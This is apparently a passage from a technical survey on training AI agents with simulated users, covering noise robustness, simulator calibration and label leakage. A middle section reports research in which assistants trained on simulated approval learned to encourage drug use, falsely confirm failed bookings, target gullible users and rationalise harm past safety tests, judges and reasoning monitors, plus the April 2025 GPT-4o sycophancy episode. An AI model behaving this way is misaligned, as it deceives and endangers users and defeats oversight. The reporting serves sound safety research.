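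STAGPO's other leads over GRPO shrink or become uncertain when both methods start with the same warm-up. Bao and colleagues report a 16.6-point lead for the smaller model on τ²-bench, but it falls to 1.0 point when GRPO also gets the warm-up. On ToolWOZ, the larger model's lead falls from 6.7 points to 4.3, with one training run for each method. When the larger models train and test with clear customers, STAGPO scores 88.1% and GRPO 87.9%.

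STAGPO also gives only limited support to training with masked customers. When tested on heavily masked customers, the smaller STAGPO agents scored 76.8% if they had trained on such customers and 72.9% if they had trained on clear ones. The larger agents scored 81.5% and 80.8%, respectively. The benefit may be real for the smaller model, since all three runs with masked customers scored higher than both runs with clear ones.

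### Difficult customers who still say everything

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) simulates customers who are difficult in four ways. They request services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, lose their temper, or send very short or unfinished messages. Customers who wandered off the subject reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative customers.

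Besides testing existing models, Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated booking conversations, either with cooperative customers only or with equal shares of the four difficult kinds of customer added. Bao and colleagues describe the study only as a test of existing models.

| Customer in the test | Trained with cooperative customers only | Trained with difficult customers too |
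|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Requests unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Wanders off the subject | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Loses their temper | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

The largest gain, 24.5 points, is for customers who ask for something impossible, such as a window seat when the booking tool can't reserve one. The agent can learn a simple response, which is to decline the request and continue with the rest of the booking. An agent trained only with cooperative customers gets no practice at declining.

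Training on more of the incomplete messages raised success with them further, to 82.3%. These messages look like masking, but Shim and colleagues' simulator keeps track of what it has said. If it cuts a message off at "I want to res", it treats the rest as unsent and supplies it later. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the customer had not supplied all the necessary information. Their agent therefore gets the information it needs, though in a messy conversation, while Bao and colleagues' agent has to recover facts that the customer won't volunteer again.

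### Noise that improved the agent

The delivery company Meituan reports gains from training a much larger model with noise. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 has 560 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares versions trained with and without noise. It tests them on τ²-bench and on VitaBench, which includes tasks such as food delivery and travel. The noise makes customers ambiguous or unpredictable and makes tools fail or return partial results. The tasks stay solvable, and the noise increases as the model learns to handle it.

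| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

Training with noise raised scores on the noisy tests by 4.9 and 7.2 points, and on the ordinary tests by about one point. Meituan doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the gains on the ordinary tests could easily be chance.

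Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, describe a similar method in more detail and apply it to Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Several of them work at Meituan, so this is not independent confirmation. At most half of the attempts at each task contain noise. The method calculates advantages separately for noisy and clean attempts, for the same reason that Suh and colleagues used one persona per GRPO group. It adds more noise only when the agent's success rate with noise is within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise.

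Their noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark that many of the same researchers built. The method raised success on these tests by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one, compared with the same algorithm without noise. It improved results in all six kinds of task for both models. However, the training noise is similar to the test noise, so the gains may be smaller with other difficulties.

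Chen and colleagues also found that too much noise does harm. On food-delivery tasks, they compared the full method for the smaller model with a version that put noise into every attempt:

| Training | Noisy test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Noise in up to half of the attempts, increasing gradually | 21.5% | 22.3% |

The middle row agrees with Bao and colleagues' τ²-bench results, in which constant masking didn't help with masked customers and made the larger agent worse with clear ones. The two studies' results differ for mixed and gradually increasing noise, which helped in one study but not clearly in the other. The studies also implemented this noise differently. Bao and colleagues raised the masking rate on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the agent was performing.

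The noise also differed. Chen and colleagues and Meituan both trained with customer noise and tool noise, but neither tested the two separately, so training with tool noise could account for all of their gains. An agent can learn general responses to a failing tool, such as trying again or checking the result another way.

Even where the studies overlap, the conflict may be small, because an average gain of 4 or 5 points would be hard to detect in Bao and colleagues' experiments. Their three identical GRPO runs differed by up to 6.1 points without the warm-up and by up to 13.8 points after it. A developer can reasonably include some noisy conversations alongside clean ones, but none of these studies tested the resulting agents with people.

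## When simulated approval rewards manipulation and deception

When the simulated user also rates the assistant, errors in the simulation can change what counts as success, whereas missing sentences and failing tools only make the assistant's job harder. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Within a few rounds of training on a simulated user's approval, it was encouraging users to take drugs and telling them it had made bookings that didn't exist.

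### Turning ratings into thumbs

Companies that run chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and some already train on them. A thumb applies to a single reply, so it doesn't provide the pairs that DPO needs. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single labelled replies instead. With equal weight on both labels, its loss for one reply is

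$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta(h-z)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-h)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases} \qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $h$ measures how much more probable training has made the reply, and $z$ is a baseline that measures how far the assistant's replies in general have moved from the reference model. The loss falls when $h$ rises above $z$ for liked replies and drops below it for disliked ones.

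Williams and colleagues ran KTO in a loop. Each round starts from new situations, drawn from about 130,000 that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. The assistant replies, and the simulated user, in most settings also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rates the reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The program doesn't take a single number. It reads off the probability $P(k)$ that the simulator gives to each rating $k$ and calculates the average:

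$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

The top sixteenth of the conversations then get a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, 10 get each rating and the other 140 are left out of training. After one pass of KTO, the updated assistant holds new conversations, and the loop repeats until the ratings stop rising.

These ratings are relative, so a sixteenth of replies get a thumbs-up even in the first round, when nearly all replies are responsible. With an easily flattered user, these will tend to be the slightly more indulgent ones, so the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent assistant. This probably helps explain how a safe model reached extreme behaviour so quickly, even though the method finds new behaviour only by random sampling.

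### What earned approval

In the therapy setting, users describe problems such as drinking, gambling or violence, and approve when the chatbot supports what they already want to do. One user, a chef who has overdosed on heroin, wonders about taking a little before a food critic's visit, and the trained model calls it a great idea. It also encourages a pharmacist to sell her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets, and tells her how to keep anyone from noticing.

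In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this. Users tend to give low ratings when the assistant mentions an error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to raise doubts about whether the user should book, or to carry on as if there had been no error. In one conversation, the reservation system returned an error, and the model then congratulated a couple on their anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant.

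In the third setting, the user asks for advice about a risk they haven't yet taken. After the assistant replies, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program randomly decides whether they do, using that probability. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. When a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the medication that prevents rejection, the model advised trusting their gut. In the last setting, on political questions, the model learned to infer the user's views from the question and agree with them, even when the user favoured violence.

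Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost all conversations, though it behaved badly in some about risky actions and often agreed with users' political views. After training, harmful behaviour was much more common in every setting. GPT-4o-mini rated most of the behaviour, so the exact rates depend on its ratings, but for risky advice the program could count how often users took the risk. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. Some of the behaviour also spread between settings. A model trained only on risky advice consistently made false claims about bookings.

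### Two users in a hundred

In these experiments, every simulated user is gameable, meaning that the assistant can win their approval through harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they also tested a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that gameable users approve of validation, even of harmful behaviour, while the others approve of compassionate replies that encourage growth and set boundaries.

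The assistant also gets notes about each user, like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. For gameable users, the notes include traits such as following suggestions without question. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies and to treat everybody else normally. In one example, a chef called Mateo writes that he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance when they described him as gullible.

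Suppose ordinary users rate honest replies 8 and harmful ones 2, while gameable users rate honest replies 4 and harmful ones 9. An assistant then gets the highest ratings by giving honest replies to ordinary users and harmful replies to gameable ones.

| Assistant's strategy | Ordinary users' rating | Gameable users' rating | Average, 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
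| Harmful with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

If $g$ is the share of gameable users, switching from honesty to the targeted strategy raises the average by $g(9-4)$, here 0.1 points out of 10, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. But the model is trained on individual conversations, and the targeted strategy scores 5 points higher in each conversation with a gameable user, however few such users there are.

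Selecting the highest- and lowest-rated conversations gives rare users more influence. Suppose the program ranks 1,600 conversations together, and all the replies are honest. The 32 gameable users, 2% of the total, give the lowest ratings, so 32 of the 100 thumbs-down labels penalize the assistant for being honest with them. If the assistant gives one of these users a harmful reply, the user's rating of 9 puts that reply among the thumbs-up examples.

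In the experiment, the amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of all users. A post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests this is because the number of examples from gameable users probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can talk about Paris even though little of its training data is about Paris.

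The assistant does have to recognise these users, though. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the assistant can read about them. With the ratings in the table, a harmful reply earns more on average if

$$5q > 6(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, if } q > \tfrac{6}{11} \approx 55\%$$

When only 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the probability that a particular user is gameable to 55%. A note that the user is gullible could be that strong. When half of all users are gameable, a clue only 1.2 times as common is enough to reach 55%.

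Williams and colleagues also tested weaker and stranger clues, but with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user had identical opening situations, so the assistant could tell them apart only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. These experiments show that the clue needn't be related to gullibility, but not whether a model would learn to target users who are both rare and hard to recognise.

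### Good scores on safety tests

Standard tests detected little of this. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a user's hint changes the accuracy of quiz answers, and another measures how much the user's attitude to a poem or argument changes the feedback on it. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Higher scores are worse.

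| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

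The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same as before training, because the test questions don't include notes about a gullible user. Reading real conversations at random is also unreliable. If the harm is confined to 2% of conversations, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of it. A reader of the researchers' post suggested including each user's notes in the tests. The researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

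Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user, but far more often it presented the harmful advice as for the user's own good. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, but the model wrote that they were wrong. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would miss most cases like this. Written reasoning can also differ from whatever produced the reply, so it is weak evidence about the model's motives.

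### Adding safety data, and adding a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of preference pairs, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The better reply in each pair became a thumbs-up example and the worse one a thumbs-down. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but not in therapy, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy model's test scores still improved a great deal, as the table shows, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

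The second remedy was an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, on which it removed any conversation scoring above 2. In the therapy setting, the untrained model scored about 2. They also tried training on the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

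| Setting | What the judge removed | What the assistant still learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Most of the harmful conversations | To encourage harmful behaviour, though less often |
| Political questions | Most of the harmful conversations | To agree with extreme views |
| Booking | False claims of success, but not attempts to put the user off | To talk users out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | Only part of the subtle encouragement | To steer users towards the risk |

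In therapy and politics, the assistant learned harmful behaviour even though the judge recognised it as harmful. In their post, the researchers suggest that the model extrapolated. Suppose replies are rated from 0 to 10 for indulgence, and the judge removes everything above 4 as harmful. The remaining thumbs-up examples are mostly 3s and 4s, and the thumbs-down ones mostly 0s and 1s, so the assistant still learns that more indulgence is better. It soon produces 5s and 6s. The judge removes those, but the assistant keeps learning the same pattern from the examples that remain. In the therapy setting, the judge was eventually removing almost every conversation. If this explanation is right, removing all the harmful examples isn't enough. A developer would also have to make sure that users don't consistently prefer the acceptable replies that are closest to being harmful.

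The booking task failed in a different way. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After ordinary training on approval, the model invented ticket details. After training with the judge, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer before buying a ticket, but it still didn't mention that its tool call had failed. The judge could see the failed call, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, but it let replies like this through. A database check like those used in customer-service training would expose a false booking, but if the customer decides not to book, there is no record to compare.

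The new behaviour is arguably worse for the user, because someone who gave up on the festival may never learn that the tool had failed, while someone with a false booking finds out on arrival. Carroll compares the situation to whack-a-mole. As long as the user's ratings reward hiding the error, the tool can still get high ratings by hiding it in ways that haven't been blocked.

After the talk, a listener asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude them from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the trained model can sometimes name the traits it responds to. Excluding these users might work for therapy, but it wouldn't help with bookings, where every user is gameable because none of them can see the tool calls.

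### Users designed to be exploited

A fair objection is that the researchers designed the simulation to have the weakness they then found. They instructed gameable users to reward validation, made the booking tool fail every time, and gave users a good experience whenever they took a harmful risk. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They add that, given the 2% result, a small minority of gameable users is enough for it to emerge. They also give reasons to expect such a minority: people like having their views confirmed, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, they don't see everything an assistant does, and a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

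The reply is most convincing for bookings, because a sensible customer would also thank an assistant that claimed to have reserved a table. Developers can also create a gameable simulated user by accident. In Zhou and colleagues' airline test, the simulated user, GPT-4o, had no instruction to be gullible, but it let the agent add bags to the wrong reservation. For therapy, the reply depends on more assumptions. Real users must reward harmful advice, bother to rate it, and write notes or messages that identify them clearly enough. For risky advice, the reply also assumes that users have a good experience, although someone who skips a dose of medication may well feel fine that evening.

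The study had no human participants. Testing people in these settings would have been expensive and, for users with addictions, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This pattern is suggestive, but those platforms differ from others in many ways, including who uses them and why.

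### ChatGPT in April 2025

A milder case occurred with real users a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

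The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

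The warning signs resembled those in the simulation. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Developers can't detect this problem from average user approval, because approval also rises when a model gets better at winning it.

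The two cases also differ in important ways. OpenAI describes a general change in manner and does not claim that the model deceived people about its actions or singled out vulnerable users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also one reward among several, whereas Williams and colleagues' basic experiments had little to offset the user's ratings. But OpenAI's scale was far larger. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were gameable, that would be 10 million people, more than enough to learn from if the number of examples matters more than their share.

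In the shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the booking example, this would help against false confirmations, because the customer eventually arrives at the restaurant and finds no reservation. It would help less in the film festival example, where the customer may stay satisfied. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

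### Why accurate preferences are not enough

It would be convenient if all this came from badly measured preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a largely theoretical paper, argues that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences themselves. It assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under those assumptions, training changes the odds of an agreeable reply over an honest one by a fixed factor:

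$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{agreeable})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agreeable})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the agreeable reply's lead in reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose the agreeable reply 57% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.3, and the untrained model gives it 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 20, and the trained model gives the agreeable reply 69% of the time. Training can therefore turn a slight preference into a strong tendency even when every label is correct. If a simulated user favours flattery more than people do, $\delta$ is larger and the trained model gives the agreeable reply even more often.

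With this formula, the developer can also bring the rate in this example back to 10% by subtracting 0.3 from the reward whenever a detector recognises undue agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes this as fairly straightforward with a reliable detector, and focuses instead on whether it would lose some of the other benefits of training on preferences. But a detector might miss cases like the one in the booking experiment, where agreeing that subtitles are tiring is reasonable in itself and harmful only because it hides a failed booking. The paper also presents its analysis as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or oversight by models, but GPT-4o-mini's record as a judge suggests that oversight by models can have exploitable gaps too.

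Reinforcement learning can also reduce sycophancy if it rewards something other than approval. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trained how models reason and measured whether they stayed truthful when users pushed them towards a wrong answer. The training raised truthfulness by 31.9% to 46.4% compared with the same conditions without it. Simply asking the models to reason step by step often made them less truthful, by up to 6.4%. Those tests have correct answers to check against, unlike a conversation in which a user asks whether to quit smoking after 25 years.

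## Training the simulator and keeping it accurate

Filters, robust losses and LLM judges limit the damage from a simulated user's mistakes. A developer can also make the simulated user more accurate by training it to behave as people do. Suh and colleagues' human study suggests that this helps, since people preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator. But such a simulator is trained on conversations with an earlier assistant, and the new assistant soon behaves differently from that one.

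### Old conversations and new assistants

People adapt to the assistant they are talking to. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) recorded people shopping for shoes with assistants that followed different instructions. Shoppers refined their request step by step in 50.8% of conversations with a hesitant assistant, but in 8.2% of those with an assistant called the Patient Guide. A simulator trained only on conversations with the Patient Guide would have few examples of people narrowing down a request.

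A simulator learns from people's responses to a limited set of messages and has to extrapolate to others. As training changes the assistant, the simulator has to extrapolate more often, and each wrong prediction also affects the turns that follow. Because people respond to what the assistant writes, a simulator that accurately predicted their responses to every possible message would work with any assistant.

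*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a preprint from May 2026 that tested a small assistant, derives a limit on the resulting error. Let $\delta_i$ measure how much the simulator's likely next messages at turn $i$ differ from a person's, given the same conversation so far. For an assistant $\pi$ and a conversation of $H$ turns,

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

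Here $J$ is the expected total reward with people or with the simulator, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn. Early errors get more weight because more turns follow them. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten, so the limit grows roughly as the square of the conversation's length.

This is a worst case, and it assumes a reward at every turn. The preprint's experiments give a single reward at the end of the conversation. For that setup, the same proof gives a limit of $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$, which is $5\delta$ for five turns and $10\delta$ for ten. The limit still grows with the length of the conversation, but linearly rather than quadratically.

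Training on recorded conversations has a corresponding problem, the covariate shift that Gao and colleagues described. In the preprint's example, a maths tutor trained only on recordings has had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The proposed method, calibrated interactive reinforcement learning, is meant to fix both problems by first training the simulator and then having the assistant practise in live conversations with it.

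### Calibrating the user, then training the assistant

The simulator is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. It trains on the user's side of 1,860 conversations about mathematics and 16,028 about editing documents. At each turn, it learns to predict the user's next message from the task, the correct solution, the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. The simulator doesn't change after this training.

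The assistant, Gemma-3-4B-IT, then trains with GRPO. It holds 32 conversations about each task, each with up to seven exchanges. For math tasks, the reward is 1 if an LLM judge finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. For document tasks, the reward is BLEU, which measures how closely the final text overlaps with a reference.

According to the appendices, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in the calibration conversations, although the main text describes them as real human interactions. It was instructed to be vague at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. Calibration therefore taught a small model to imitate a larger model's role-play instead of human users.

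| How the assistant trained | Mathematics: correct answers (%) | Documents: BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| CollabLLM's offline method | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
| On recorded conversations | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| With the uncalibrated simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| With the calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The margins are standard deviations over three runs, with 200 test tasks of each kind. Calibration helped most clearly in document editing. Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant 6 points worse than no training, and its average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Calibration prevented this, but the result is only 0.8 points better than training on recordings, which is within the spread between runs. In mathematics, live practice with the calibrated simulator clearly beat training on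 recordings. Calibration seems to add a further 2.2 points there, but that is only about one standard error.

These results are harder to interpret because the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate Qwen3-235B, the model that played the user in the test and judged the answers. The preprint calls this test setup independent of the simulator used in training, but the assistant trained with the calibrated simulator had in effect practised with a copy of the test user. The experiment does support the narrower claim that an assistant does better with a given kind of user if its simulator has been fitted to that kind of user. Fitting a simulator to people is harder, because they vary far more than one language model does.

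Some of the gain in mathematics may have little to do with users. The preprint examines 29 problems that the untrained assistant failed and the trained one solved. It attributes 62% of these successes to solving the problem more directly, 24% to reading the expression correctly and 14% to better algebra. In one case, the trained assistant read a nested square root correctly the first time, while the untrained one misread it and repeated the mistake through 14 turns despite the user's corrections.

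### Labels that give away the ending

Developers often want a particular kind of simulated user, such as a customer who gets frustrated. A common method is to have a language model read each recorded conversation to the end and label it, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write the user's messages with that label in its instructions. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that such labels leak information about later turns in the conversation.

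Suppose a shop assistant can recommend one of two pairs of shoes. Customers buy 80% of the time when it recommends the better pair and 20% of the time when it recommends the worse one. An old assistant recommended each pair half the time, so half of the recorded conversations have the label "buys". The simulator learns to buy when its label is "buys". A new assistant then recommends the better pair every time. With people, its success rate would be 80%. With the simulator, it stays at 50%, because the label determines the outcome before the assistant writes anything. Training with this simulator would therefore not teach an assistant to recommend the better pair.

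The same thing happened in an experiment with four shopping assistants. When the simulator's label was "ends frustrated", the simulated shopper became frustrated in 75% to 78% of conversations with each assistant, however well it behaved. The researchers then replaced that label with low patience, a trait a person could have before the conversation, and let the shopper's mood change from turn to turn. The shopper now became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with an assistant that acted as a dry, wordy expert and 9.8% of those with one that acted as a sympathetic listener. A developer could use that difference to train an assistant to calm people down.

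Hidden goals can also leak information from later turns if a model summarises them from complete conversations, as in Suh and colleagues' experiments. In the landlord example, the goal includes keeping the request for a repair date, but the person may have thought to say so only after the recorded assistant deleted the request. A simulator that has this goal from the start might mention it in the first message, making the assistant's task easier than it was with the person. Short, general goals like UserLM's probably leak less.

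To follow the error over a conversation, Tennenholtz and colleagues take each simulated message and compare two probabilities. One, $a_t$, is how likely real users of the new assistant would be to write the message at turn $t$, given the label and the conversation so far. The other, $b_t$, is how likely the simulator was to write it. Multiplying the ratios over $T$ turns gives

$$W_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

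With a perfect simulator, every ratio is 1, and so is the product. Otherwise the product varies from one conversation to another. If the ratio at each turn has variance at least $\eta$, the product has variance at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$, so its variance grows at least geometrically with the number of turns $T$.

The researchers estimated these ratios with classifiers trained on human conversations. They ran 1,000 simulated conversations with each of four assistants that were not used in training the simulators. The table gives the variance of $W_T$.

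| Simulator | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the whole conversation | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 5.14 |
| The same, with the assistant's instructions | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| State updated at each turn | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| The same, with the assistant's instructions | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With the usual kind of label, the variance nearly triples at every turn. If the simulator also receives the assistant's instructions, which indicate what sort of assistant to expect, the variance rises more slowly but still close to doubles each turn, from 0.15 at two turns to 0.94 at five. In the last two rows, the simulator writes down the user's current mood, mental effort and intention before each message, based only on the conversation so far, instead of using one label for the whole conversation. The variance then grows by 0.03 or less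 per turn.

The comparison somewhat favours these last two simulators, because their ratios are calculated from the turn-by-turn states instead of the label, and in theory those ratios are exactly 1. But a simpler measure, the variance between conversations in the total number of words a user writes, gives the same ranking. At five turns, this variance was 4.89 times the human value with the usual labels, and 1.02 times with updated states and the assistant's instructions. The estimate of 4.89 is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 8.30.

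A language model labels the user's state at each turn of the training conversations, and it makes mistakes. To test how much these mistakes matter, Tennenholtz and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with random ones. The variance in words at five turns rose from 1.02 to 1.26 times the human value, still far below 4.89. But the simulator's states agreed less with the emotions shoppers had reported, with the F1 score falling from 0.61 to 0.44. A 20% bias that turned negative states into neutral ones raised the variance slightly more, to 1.31. That bias could be worse for training an assistant than one would expect from these numbers, because a simulated user that is too content approves of replies that would annoy people.

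Updated states worked less well on general chat from WildChat. People wrote highly detailed requests in 11.5% of conversations, while the simulator with updated states did so in 21.1% and one with whole-conversation labels did so in 24.5%. Tennenholtz and colleagues built their simulators to test assistants and did not train any assistant with them.

### Learning from a detector

Meshi and colleagues' detector could tell simulated shoppers from human ones almost perfectly. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector of this kind to improve the simulator. The researchers work with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot, and start with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on up to 160,000 real sessions.

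The detector reads a session and, after each user message, estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The message's reward is the change in the log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

For example, a message that lowers the estimate from 50% to 20% gets a reward of −1.39. The simulator writes eight alternatives to each of the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. The best and worst alternatives become a preference pair if the best makes the session look more real and the worst makes it look less real. The simulator trains on these pairs with DPO. The researchers then train a new detector on the improved simulator's sessions and repeat the process, for three rounds in all. If they kept the old detector, the simulator could learn to fool it without becoming more realistic.

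Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulated users bring out the same faults in a chatbot as real users do, using GPT-5 to identify the faults. With real users, 3.02% of the chatbot's messages had a fault, such as dismissing the user's feelings. The rate was between 3.07% and 3.31% with fine-tuned simulators, but between 0.98% and 2.54% with role-players, because they were too compliant.

Matching the average problem rate is easier than identifying which versions of the chatbot have higher rates. Across 14 versions, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates was 0.53 for the simulator fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions. The same Llama model without fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.63. The correlation was 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL and 0.78 after the third. The mix of problems also came closer to the real one in every round. With only 14 versions, though, the 95% intervals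 are roughly 0 to 0.83 before DIAL and 0.51 to 0.94 after two rounds, and each result comes from a single training run.

The correlation with real problem rates is better evidence than the simulator's success in fooling the detector, because a detector may rely on harmless details. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the simulator or ask people to judge the simulated sessions.

### Matching whole conversations

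A simulator can write believable messages and still make decisions that people wouldn't. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulations of customers who contact merchants through a mobile app. Real customers left their contact details in 51% of sessions. General chat models playing the same customers did so in 6% to 80% of sessions, depending on the model.

TRACER's simulator writes a score for the customer's level of interest before each message. It first learns from 8,040 real sessions, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has added these scores. It then talks to the merchants' assistant and gets a reward for ending with the same score as the real customer, and another for reaching it by a similar path:

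$$R_{\text{path}} = \eta\,\exp\!\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T^* - T|}{T}\right]$$

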